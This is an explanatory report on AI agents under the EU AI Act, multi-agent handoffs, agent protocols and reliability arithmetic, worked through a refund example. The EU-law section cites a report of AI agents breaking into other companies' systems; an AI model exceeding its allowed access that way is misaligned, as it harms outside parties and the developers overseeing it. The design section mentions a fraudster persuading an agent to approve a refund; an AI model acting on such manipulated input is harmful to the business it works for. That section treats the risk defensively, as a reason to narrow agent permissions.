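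The definition's examples of outputs caused doubt because they are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and a payment is not obviously any of these. MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reported questions about whether agents always qualify as AI systems. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, reported that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, answered that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems. The security company Netskope objects in *Agents and the EU Act* that her answer avoided the question of whether an action is an output.

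The doubt is hard to sustain, because a tool call is text that the model generates and is therefore already an output. The refund that follows is that output's influence on the environment. The words "such as" also show that the list is not exhaustive. The European Commission now considers the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models "sufficient to cover AI agents", but it calls its views preliminary and published them on a help page, which does not bind a court.

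Under the Act, how a system is used matters more than what it is called. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent's obligations depend on the domain it works in, the kind of external actions it takes, and whose rights those actions affect. An agent that handles refunds mainly faces transparency rules and data protection law. If a company uses the same model and loop to rank job applicants, the system becomes high-risk, even if the company calls it a workflow. The much heavier requirements for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

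Whether "agentic AI" requires more than one agent matters less legally than Osmond and Jego suggest. They warn that reserving the term for groups of agents creates "a *de facto* safe harbour" for single ones. That would be true if a legislature copied the OECD's or the EDPS's definition into a binding rule, but both are currently descriptions and exempt nobody. Data protection law applies to Dana's order history however many agents read it. The practical danger is that a company with one powerful agent assumes that guidance on "agentic AI" doesn't apply to it.

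Two EU legal rules already depend on degrees of autonomy, so a definition that treats autonomy as all or nothing would be of no use in applying them. The European Commission says that a general-purpose model's level of autonomy and its use of tools "can be decisive" when it designates the model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the company that provides it. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing. Freshfields notes that not every agentic workflow falls under that article. If an employee genuinely reviews a decision, it is no longer solely automated.

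Lawyers disagree about how far the Act extends, and some of these disputes will remain even with an agreed definition. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems and that the EU's AI Office is now looking into both developers.

How a developer divides the work can also affect which duties apply to which agent. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* explains that this rule does not cover an agent that communicates only with other machines, though other requirements may still apply. If the shop splits its refund agent in two, the agent that writes to Dana needs the notice, but the one that checks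 the policy and decides whether she gets her £39 does not.

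## How does a chain of specialised agents carry out a task?

The shop could divide the work on Dana's refund among four agents. An intake agent would read her message and find the order, a policy agent would decide whether she qualifies, a payment agent would send the money, and a message agent would write back to her. A handoff is any point in this chain where one agent passes instructions, data or results to another.

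### What makes an agent specialised

All four agents may well run on the same model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) names only three things that distinguish one agent from another: its context, its scaffolding (roughly, the harness) and its model. A developer can therefore specialise an agent by changing its instructions, tools, permissions and memory, without training a model. In the earlier formula for an agent's next action, each agent $i$ has its own system prompt and tool list $s_i$ and memory $M_i$, but all the agents can share the weights $\theta$. The sample code in Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout, both for the agent that writes software and for the one that tests it.

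The shop's four agents might look like this:

| Agent | Instructions | Tools | Long-term memory | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Find the order and state the complaint | `find_order` | Past contacts with the customer | Nothing |
| Policy | Decide whether the returns policy covers the complaint | `read_policy` | Past decisions | Nothing |
| Payment | Pay approved refunds | `issue_refund` | None | Money, up to £50 per order |
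| Message | Tell the customer the outcome | `send_email` | None | What the customer receives |

Giving an agent a job title seems to do little on its own. Anthropic gave teams of agents twelve hours to make a text-based fantasy game. One version of the prompt told them to form teams, another prescribed roles such as core programming and play testing, and another appointed one agent as chief executive. The games were bad under all three prompts, with little difference between them. In an early version of the test, 18 of 30 agents running on the same model chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work on the code. Tools and permissions specialise agents more firmly because the harness enforces them.

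The research systems that made such chains popular in 2023 often gave their agents job titles. In ChatDev, which imitated a software company, agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester talked in pairs during each phase of a project. MetaGPT used similar roles, but its agents exchanged standard documents, such as requirements and designs. AutoGen, a framework from Microsoft, let developers set up conversations among agents, tools and people. Anthropic has since tried dividing software work among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, and found that the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work.

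### Why designers divide the work

One reason to split a task among agents is to give each part a clean context window. Anthropic warns that a model's answers can get worse as irrelevant material accumulates in its input, and that an agent with more than about 20 tools often struggles to choose the right one. In its example, an agent that works across three business platforms has over 40 tools, and a developer splits them among specialists with about ten each. This reason is weaker than it used to be, because harnesses can now compress old context and models can search for tools when they need them. Anthropic says tool search cuts token use by up to 85%.

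Several agents can also work at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that running three to five agents in parallel, each making several tool calls at a time, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. The comparison is with the company's earlier agents, which searched one step at a time. A group often takes longer overall than a single agent because it does much more computation, and Anthropic now describes the main benefit as thoroughness. Little of Dana's refund can be done in parallel, since the payment has to wait for the decision.

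A designer can use cheaper models for the easy parts. The research system used Claude Opus 4 for its lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 for the others. But Anthropic estimates that a group of agents uses three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. If a chain uses $k$ times as many tokens, it saves money only when its average price per token is below $1/k$ of the single agent's. At $k = 3$, the average price has to be more than two thirds lower.

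The shop's best reason for dividing the job among agents is probably narrower permissions. When one agent does everything, a model that can call `issue_refund` reads the fraudster's story directly. In the chain, the payment agent never reads the customer's words. This protection is only partial, since a fraudster who persuades the policy agent still gets an approval. Apart from permissions, the case for dividing this job is weak. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a guide for companies, lists processing returns among the tasks that a single agent handles efficiently.

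### Who decides the next step

In a **fixed sequence**, the programmer decides the order in which the agents run. Code calls the intake agent, then the policy agent, then the payment agent, then the message agent, perhaps with a branch that skips payment after a refusal. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) compares this to an assembly line, where skilled workers make decisions at each station but someone designed the line beforehand. Within its stage, an agent can choose its own tool calls. It sees its instructions, the previous agent's output and its own tool results. If the policy agent needs a photograph of the leak, it can't ask Dana for one unless the programmer has written a route for that.

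With **routing**, a model reads the request and picks a specialist to handle it. Anthropic describes an online shop that separates questions about orders, questions about products, and complaints. The router receives the request and a description of each specialist. The chosen specialist receives the request and may take over the conversation, while the others receive nothing. Routing can also choose between models, such as by sending easy tasks to Anthropic's Haiku and harder ones to its larger model, Sonnet. A routing mistake is hard to undo because the router has usually finished by the time the mistake matters. If the router misclassifies Dana's complaint as a product question, an agent with no access to refunds may advise her on descaling her kettle.

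An **orchestrator**, the central agent that assigns parts of a task to workers, chooses the next step after each result, so the order of steps can change during the run. A worker can be implemented as a tool. The harness lists something like `ask_policy_agent`, the argument is the assignment, and the observation is the worker's answer. The worker receives its assignment but not the orchestrator's conversation with Dana, and the orchestrator receives the answer but not the searches behind it. A worker can also have its own workers, which Anthropic notes are not visible to the orchestrator.

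The workers don't communicate directly, so any information one of them finds that another needs has to go through the orchestrator. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a code review in which the security agent finds a flaw that affects the architecture agent's analysis. The orchestrator has to recognise the connection and pass the finding on to the architecture agent.

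In a **producer and reviewer** pair, the producer writes a draft, and the reviewer either accepts it or returns it with comments. The loop ends when the reviewer accepts a draft or after a set number of rounds. If the rounds run out, the harness may call in a person. The reviewer needs the draft, the criteria and something to compare the draft with, but doesn't need to know how the producer wrote it. At the shop, a reviewer could compare the email to Dana with the payment system's record before the email is sent.

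Real systems often combine these. An orchestrator could run the shop's customer service, with a fixed sequence for refunds and a reviewer for outgoing emails.

### Four handoffs for one kettle

Suppose the shop uses the fixed sequence, and Dana adds to her complaint that she has closed the card she paid with. The agents then pass on the following.

| Handoff | Content | What the receiver does not get |
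|---|---|---|
| Intake to policy | Order: 48213. Item: kettle. Price: £39. Delivered: 21 April. Complaint received: 3 May. Fault: leaks from base. Request: refund. | Dana's own message, including the closed card, and the rest of the order record |
| Policy to payment | Order: 48213. Decision: approve. Amount: £39. Reason: damaged goods, within 30 days. | The policy page, the dates and the description of the fault |
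| Payment to message | Order: 48213. Status: paid. Amount: £39. Method: original card. Confirmation: R-7719. | The payment system's full response |
| Message to Dana | "We have refunded £39 to the card you used for order 48213. Your reference is R-7719." | How the shop reached the decision |

Every agent followed its instructions, but the shop sent the money to a closed card. The intake form had no field for payment details, so the sentence about the card, which the payment agent needed, was lost at the first handoff. The same form had also kept a fraudster's story from reaching that agent.

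The loss can be stated exactly. Let $h$ be everything the intake agent has seen, and let $g$ be the procedure that turns it into a handoff, so the next agent starts from $m = g(h)$. If some other history $h'$ would have produced the same handoff, then

$$g(h) = g(h') \;\Rightarrow\; p_\theta(a \mid s, g(h)) = p_\theta(a \mid s, g(h'))$$

for every action $a$. The receiver is equally likely to take any given action in both cases, unless it has a tool that lets it go back to the source. Here $h$ contains the sentence about the card and $h'$ does not. A stronger model in the payment role would send the money to the same place.

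### What a handoff can carry

With free text, the intake agent could have mentioned the closed card in a short paragraph, and the policy agent could have copied the relevant part into its own. But each agent would have had to decide to mention the card, and the payment agent would have had to find the amount and order number in prose. Ordinary software can check structured fields more easily, for example by rejecting a handoff with no amount, but the fields hold only what the designer expected. A sensible compromise for the shop is to keep the fields and add Dana's original message, or at least a field for anything that doesn't fit elsewhere.

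Long histories usually need to be summarised, and a summary that suits one agent may be useless to another. In an example from Anthropic, a support agent diagnoses a technical fault while a second agent looks up the order. The lookup returns more than 2,000 tokens, but the second agent passes on only the order's status and purchase date, in 50 to 100 tokens. That is enough for the support agent, but Dana's policy agent would need the delivery date, because the shop's thirty days run from delivery.

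A missing delivery date is easy to notice, but it is harder to tell how a value that is present was obtained. The policy agent can't tell from "Fault: leaks from base" whether Dana wrote those words or the intake agent inferred them from a photograph. If the sender reports that no earlier refunds exist, the receiver doesn't know whether a search found none or nobody searched. Retrieval dates, links to the original records and a note of what the sender did not check would help, though they would make the handoff longer.

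Agents that talk freely don't reliably combine what each of them knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The shared facts favoured the worse option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. After a discussion, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. An agent that holds an important fact may not recognise its importance, and the others may give it too little weight once they seem to agree.

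Shared files avoid some of the copying. A worker saves its full output and passes on only a reference, so the next agent can open the original. Anthropic recommends this for code, reports and data, to avoid what it calls a "game of telephone" in which each retelling loses something. Agents can also coordinate mainly through shared files. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that worked on one codebase and, over nearly 2,000 sessions, wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the core of the Linux operating system.

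Every agent can read from and write to a shared memory, so no coordinator has to relay information. If the shop's agents shared one, the payment agent could look up Dana's message itself. Anthropic points out that the system also keeps running when one agent stops. But two agents may do the same work or respond to each other's notes indefinitely, so the designer needs a rule for stopping. A false entry, like the earlier note that Dana's refund was paid, would also reach all four agents.

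### How Anthropic's research system works

Anthropic's Research feature, as the company described it in June 2025, is an orchestrator with workers. Someone who asks it a question sets off these steps:

1. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan to memory, because the harness cuts off its context beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It creates subagents and gives each one an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of its task.
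3. Each subagent searches, judges what it has found and searches again, all in its own context window. Then it returns its findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to send out more subagents.
5. A citation agent receives the documents and the finished report, and finds the places that need citations.

The list in step 2 came from experience. At first the lead agent could give instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Early versions also created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, so the developers wrote rough limits into the prompt: one agent and three to ten tool calls to find a simple fact, and more than ten subagents only for complex research.

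The lead agent waits for every subagent in a set to finish before it continues. It can't redirect them while they work, and they can't coordinate with each other. Anthropic accepted these limits because they made the system simpler. The citation agent is better placed than most agents that receive work in a chain, because it gets the source documents along with the text that relies on them.

A newer system is much larger and relies less on messages. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They all ran on an early version of the same model and had the same kinds of tools, so only the instructions distinguished the lead. The lead was supposed to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were supposed to ask it when a task was unclear.

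The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work, and they put their proofs in a shared code repository. The researchers gave them 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and 47 results from an earlier formal proof. Martin reports that the first attempts in that earlier project failed because the agents lost track of the project's state.

The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A helper that received a proved result could therefore rely on it without knowing how another helper had found it. This makes mathematics unusually well suited to a chain of agents. The policy agent's message "Decision: approve" comes with no such proof, so the payment agent has to trust it or repeat the policy agent's work.

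### Connecting agents from different companies

So far one company has built all the agents in each chain. Two open standards make it easier to bring in tools and agents from elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI applications to outside systems. According to *MCP Is Growing Up* (Jones, 2026), the protocol's purpose is still to give these applications access to tools, data and services. The shop's payment provider could run an MCP server, a program that lists the provider's tools with their descriptions and arguments and carries out the calls. Any harness that supports MCP could then offer those tools to its model, and the shop would not have to write its own connector. The July 2026 version drops sessions, a change that the Agentic AI Foundation considers especially important for services spread over many machines.

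MCP standardises the format of a tool's description but doesn't ensure that the description is good. Anthropic found that the quality of descriptions varied widely, and built an agent that tested faulty tools and rewrote their descriptions. Agents that used the new descriptions finished their tasks in 40% less time.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how one agent delegates work to another. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final in March 2026. Ghumare (2026) reduces it to four objects in *A2A v1.0*. An agent card describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a current state. A message carries text, files or structured data, and an artifact is whatever the task produces.

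Suppose the kettle's manufacturer runs a warranty agent, and the shop's policy agent wants to know whether it will cover the cost of the refund. The run could go like this:

1. The shop's harness fetches the warranty agent's card from a standard location on the manufacturer's website, or from a registry of agents.
2. It picks a connection method that both sides support and sends a message with the model number and the fault.
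3. The warranty agent opens a task, which goes from "submitted" to "working".
4. The task changes to "input required", because the warranty agent needs a photograph of the base. The shop's agent sends one.
5. The task ends as "completed", with an artifact that accepts the claim.

The shop's developers did not have to know about the warranty agent when they wrote the policy agent. The shop would probably still need an account, since the card is public but the service behind it normally requires a login. The two protocols also work together. For example, the warranty agent might use MCP to look up the kettle in the manufacturer's database while handling the claim.

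The shop's agent would see none of that. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* aims to let agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, which Ghumare says hides the other agent's tools, memory, model and plan. Companies have good reasons to keep these private. But the shop then chooses an agent largely by its card, which the agent's owner writes, and Ghumare compares the examples on it to "product copy". If the warranty agent passes Dana's photograph to an agent at a third company, which makes the actual decision, the shop's records will show one task, its changes of state and an accepted claim. Anyone who later disputes the decision, or has to work out who is liable for it, will need records from companies that the shop may not know were involved.

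## Is a chain of agents more reliable than a single agent?

Splitting Dana's refund among four agents is more reliable than using one agent only if the shorter inputs and extra checks prevent more mistakes than the handoffs cause. In published comparisons, groups of agents do best on tasks with independent parts, such as researching a company from several sources, and worst on tasks where each step depends on the previous one. Many of the reported gains also shrink or disappear when a single agent gets as much computation as the group.

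### Reliability and average accuracy

"Reliability" has no standard definition across industries, as Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, point out. Engineers often use it for the ability to deliver a required performance over a set period and under specified conditions. For the shop, the natural version is the probability that an agent handles every one of a given number of refunds correctly. If each request fails independently with probability $\theta$, then over $N$ requests

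$$R(N) = (1-\theta)^N.$$

An agent that gets 98% of refunds right has only a 36% chance of getting through fifty without an error.

The specified conditions include the mix of requests, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that average benchmark accuracy does not account for this mix. Suppose the shop's agent mishandles 1% of returns of unwanted goods and 20% of returns of damaged goods. If a fifth of requests involve damaged goods, the agent has a 61% chance of handling ten requests in a row correctly. If a bad delivery firm raises that share to half, the chance drops to 33%, even though the agent has not changed.

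Testers can estimate consistency by running the same task several times. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, two common measures are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds in five of six runs has a single-try success rate of 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of those runs include a success, but its pass^4 is 33%. A mathematician looking for one valid proof can reasonably use pass@k, but a shop that uses an agent to pay out money needs pass^k because every run has to succeed.

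Even the best models can be much less accurate when they must answer consistently than on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when a group counted only if the model got all four variants right on four tries each. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on the stricter measure.

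These results show how mistakes cluster, but they don't predict how often a refund agent will fail, because the models had no tools, the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The top five models averaged about 97% on single tries. If tries were independent, all sixteen would succeed only about 60% of the time. They did so 86% of the time, because a model that fails a question once tends to fail it again. Failures across variants were close to independent. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four tries right on 93.8% of individual questions. If the variants were independent, it would score 77.4% on groups of four, and it scored 80.5%. A shop would therefore learn more from testing its agent on many slightly different refunds than from running Dana's case a hundred times.

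### The series rule

In a chain of $n$ stages, let $p_i$ be the probability that stage $i$ is correct when everything before it was correct. If the result is right only when every stage is right, then

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

If each of the shop's four agents succeeded 95% of the time, the chain would complete 81% of refunds correctly. At the same rate per stage, a five-stage chain would succeed 77% of the time and a twenty-stage chain 36%. For a hundred-stage chain to succeed 90% of the time, each stage would need a success rate of $0.9^{1/100}$, or about 99.9%.

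Defined this way, the product doesn't require the agents' failures to be independent. But a developer who tests each agent separately and multiplies the scores is assuming that they are. Agents that run on the same model probably have difficulty with the same cases. Their failures are then concentrated in fewer refunds, and the chain succeeds more often than the product of those scores implies, just as Kelly's models did better on repeated questions than they would have if their errors had been independent.

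Testing each agent separately can also overstate a chain's reliability. The four agents that sent Dana's refund to a closed card could all score 100% on their own tests, because the mistake was in a handoff. The stage probabilities have to include handoff failures, or the calculation leaves out some of the errors caused by dividing the work.

The rule also doesn't account for later agents correcting earlier errors. If the message agent notices that Dana's card is closed and stops the payment, the refund may still succeed even though an earlier stage failed. The product counts only runs in which every stage succeeds, so when later agents can correct earlier ones, it is a lower bound on the chain's probability of success, provided that the stage probabilities are accurate.

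A single agent also has to find the order, apply the policy, pay the money and write to Dana, and it can fail at any of those steps, so the series rule alone doesn't show that one agent is more reliable than four. The comparison depends on how dividing the steps changes the chance of getting each one right.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar arithmetic to time in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord used results from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems and measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes. The results roughly fitted a constant risk of failure per minute of the task. An agent then has a half-life $T$, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its success on a task of length $t$ is

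$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}.$$

This is the series rule applied to many small, equal stages. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks. It would have an 80% chance of completing a task that takes about 19 minutes, and a 99% chance only if the task takes under a minute. Doubling the half-life doubles all these lengths, but tasks the agent completes 99% of the time would still be about a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time.

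Later evidence gives reason to doubt that the risk stays constant within a run. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites work by Sinha and colleagues in which accuracy per step fell as a task went on, partly because a model's earlier errors stayed in its context and made further errors more likely. Anchan and Sen also tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on arithmetic problems placed after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It got the number wrong 5.5% of the time with no added text and 6% with the most. But the share of replies missing the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%.

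Of the 51 longest-context replies that lacked the answer line, 47 still gave the right number. A person would have accepted those 47, but software that looked only for the answer line would have failed on all 51. Whether the risk stayed constant or rose depended on which mistakes were counted. In a chain, a missing line is a serious problem because the next stage is often software or another agent that requires a particular format.

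Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Hard tasks tend to fail early, so the runs that remain are mostly on easy tasks, and the average risk of failure falls over time even if each task's risk is constant. A constant failure rate can therefore summarise a varied set of tests well but describe few of the individual runs.

Design can greatly change the failure rate. Anchan and Sen recount that Meyerson and colleagues completed a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error by giving every step to fresh agents, which saw the full position of the disks and voted on the move. To have a 90% chance of finishing a million steps, a system can fail only about once in every ten million steps. Voting alone can't achieve this, because the handoffs must also lose almost no information. A short message can state a puzzle's position exactly, but it may not capture all of Dana's circumstances.

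### When a fresh context is worth a handoff

Anchan and Sen's model weighs the two costs directly. Let $p(c)$ be the chance that a step succeeds with $c$ tokens in the context, and let $\ell(c) = -\ln p(c)$, so that multiplying probabilities becomes adding losses. A task starts with $c_0$ tokens, and each step adds $k$. Over $L$ steps, a single agent that keeps everything has a total loss of

$$G_{\text{one}} = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \ell(c_0 + kt).$$

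If a new agent takes over after every step with a summary of $s$ tokens, and each handoff adds a loss $\tau$, the total is

$$G_{\text{chain}} = \ell(c_0+k) + (L-1)\big[\ell(c_0+s+k) + \tau\big].$$

The chance of success has the form $e^{-G}$ for both a single agent and a chain. If accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the context, the chain's handoffs add a risk of failure and bring no benefit. If accuracy falls as the context grows, the single agent becomes more likely to fail at each successive step, while the chain's risk per step stays the same. The chain can then be more reliable than the single agent on a long enough task.

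Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, with 400 tokens per transaction. They assume that a fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions, that the risk rises in proportion to the context, and that each handoff multiplies the chance of success by about 0.98. Those assumptions give these success rates:

| Transactions | One agent | New agent every five transactions | New agent every transaction |
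|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% | 75% |
| 22 | 52% | 68% | 52% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% | 5% |

A chain that hands over after every transaction first beats the single agent at 22 transactions, but it is never the best design in the table. In this model, the best number of steps per agent on a long task is about $\sqrt{2\tau/(\lambda k)}$, where $\lambda$ is the rise in $\ell$ for each extra token. Here the best number is four or five. Using a separate agent for each step is usually a mistake unless handoffs barely reduce reliability.

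Anchan and Sen then measured both drawbacks for gpt-oss-20b on real ledger problems and predicted that a chain would start to outperform a single agent at ten transactions. The chain did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rates were within nine percentage points of the predictions. They tested no ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so the predicted threshold of ten is unconfirmed. They also tested only one small model on one task, and a model that handles long contexts better would need a longer ledger before splitting the work helped.

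The strongest theoretical argument for a single agent is about lost information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context and $M$ a message written from that context. Since $M$ depends on $Y$ only through $C$, the data processing inequality of information theory gives

$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C),$$

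where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An agent with the full context could always write the message itself and then act on it, so the best possible use of $C$ can't be worse than the best possible use of $M$. The proof is sound, but it compares ideal readers. Tran and Kiela accept that an agent that reads a long context badly may do worse than one with a good summary.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made a more practical case in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). It argued that every action involves unstated decisions, and that agents that can't see each other's decisions will make conflicting ones. In its example, two sub-agents build parts of a Flappy Bird clone. One makes a Super Mario-style background, and the other makes a bird that doesn't match. Similarly, the shop's payment agent might refund the kettle while the message agent offers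 Dana a replacement. Cognition recommended one continuous agent with the full history, plus a model that compresses the history when a task gets too long.

The warning is sound for work whose parts have to fit together, but the remedy has the same trade-off on long tasks. An agent that replaces its history with a summary loses information in the same way as an agent that passes a summary to another agent, and in Anchan and Sen's model $\tau$ applies to both. The warning also applies less when the agents mainly read. Three agents that search different archives can waste effort on the same documents, but they are unlikely to produce incompatible parts of a product.

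### A reviewer can make good work worse

A second agent that reviews the first one's work can repair errors or introduce them. Let $q$ be the probability that a result is correct before the review. The reviewer repairs a wrong result with probability $r$ and harms a correct one with probability $h$. Afterwards, the probability that the result is correct is

$$q' = q(1-h) + (1-q)r.$$

The review changes nothing on average when $q' = q$, which happens at

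$$q^* = \frac{r}{r+h}.$$

Suppose a reviewer corrects 30% of wrong refund decisions and spoils 5% of correct ones. The review improves accuracy only if the policy agent is right less than $0.30/0.35$, or about 86%, of the time. It would raise an accuracy of 70% to 75.5%, but lower an accuracy of 95% to about 92%. At 95%, accuracy falls even though the reviewer is six times as likely to fix a given error as to spoil a given correct decision, because there are nineteen correct decisions for every wrong one.

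Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't help the good agent. After $n$ reviews,

$$q_n - q^* = (1-r-h)^n\,(q_0 - q^*),$$

so with these rates each review removes 35% of the remaining distance to 86%. Three reviews take the weaker agent from 70% to 81% and the stronger one from 95% to 88%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves the same result for rounds of debate, in which agents read each other's answers and may change their own.

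Constant rates are a simplification. The errors that remain after the first review are the ones the reviewer missed, and another copy of the same model will probably miss many of them too. Its $r$ will then be lower, which also lowers the balance point. A reviewer that can check new information, such as the payment record, has a better chance of catching those errors.

When 95% of results are already correct, a review helps only if $h$ is less than $r/19$. With $r = 0.30$, the reviewer must spoil fewer than 1.6% of correct results. The easiest way to achieve this is often to restrict what the reviewer can change. Suppose the harness checks the reviewer's edits against the order record and blocks nine in ten harmful changes, but also mistakenly blocks one in ten repairs. Then $h$ falls to 0.005 and $r$ to 0.27, and the balance point rises to 98%. The proof checker in the Fermat project is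 close to the ideal case, because no agent could replace a valid step with an invalid one and have it accepted.

### What head-to-head comparisons found

The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. In an "independent" group, software simply joins the agents' outputs. A "centralised" group has an orchestrator, the agents in a "decentralised" group debate, and a "hybrid" group does both. Averaged over the models, the results were:

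| Benchmark | One agent | Best group | Worst group's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −70% |

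The last column gives the change as a percentage of the single agent's score, not in percentage points. The average change across all groups and benchmarks was −0.3%, but the results for financial analysis and planning differed.

Kim and colleagues looked at the recorded runs to explain that difference. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings and assessed the effect on operations, and an orchestrator combined their findings. In the planning benchmark, an agent has to craft objects in a fixed order. To make a wall of diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

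They also propose a threshold of about 45%, the single-agent success rate above which adding more agents tends to hurt. This is a rough guide at best. A decentralised group still did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, which were well above the threshold, and a group with an orchestrator did 19% worse on the command-line tasks, which were below it. The threshold comes from a regression in which the effect of adding agents depends on the single agent's score. That relationship was no longer statistically significant when the researchers accounted for all the data coming from only six benchmarks.

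#### Were the computing budgets equal?

Kim and colleagues gave groups and single agents the same maximum number of iterations and describe the total reasoning tokens as matched, but other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with this. Single agents and centralised groups had almost the same overall success, 46.6% and 46.3%, but the single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. That is possible only if the groups used about three times as many tokens. The extra computation could account for some of the groups' gain in financial analysis, but it makes their losses in planning harder to explain. However, the iteration limit gave each group member fewer turns than a single agent, which is a handicap when one member has to do all the useful work.

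Anthropic reported in 2025 that its multi-agent research system scored 90.2% higher on an internal research test than the system's lead model, Claude Opus 4, did alone. It also reported that groups of agents use about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat, and single agents about four times as many. The group may therefore have used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent, so the test can't show that several agents do better than one agent given the same number of tokens. This may not matter to a customer who only wants the best report.

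Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with a group of agents, giving each the same number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested four models and five kinds of group on questions that require combining several facts. At every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, the single agent scored highest or was statistically tied with the best group. The questions had short answers and the agents had no tools, so the result is weak evidence about jobs that take hours and fill the context window.

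A group of agents can be fairly compared with one long run, or with a vote, in which the same model answers several times and software chooses the most common answer. In data from Choi and colleagues that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, a model was right 67.0% of the time on one run, five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, and a vote on the agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. Across nine published studies, groups beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also included a vote, but failed to beat the vote in 53 of them. Six of the nine studies began as sceptical audits, so these counts can't establish how often groups fail in general.

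The most recent comparisons are also mostly unfavourable to groups. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested six multi-agent designs on ten benchmarks with the older model GPT-4.1. One design, debate, scored 9.67 percentage points higher than a single agent on one programming test, but 1.96 points lower over all ten benchmarks combined, and it used 1.39 times as many tokens. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that design their own groups of agents. A vote over five answers from one model usually beat them, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exceptions were on very hard mathematics questions with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

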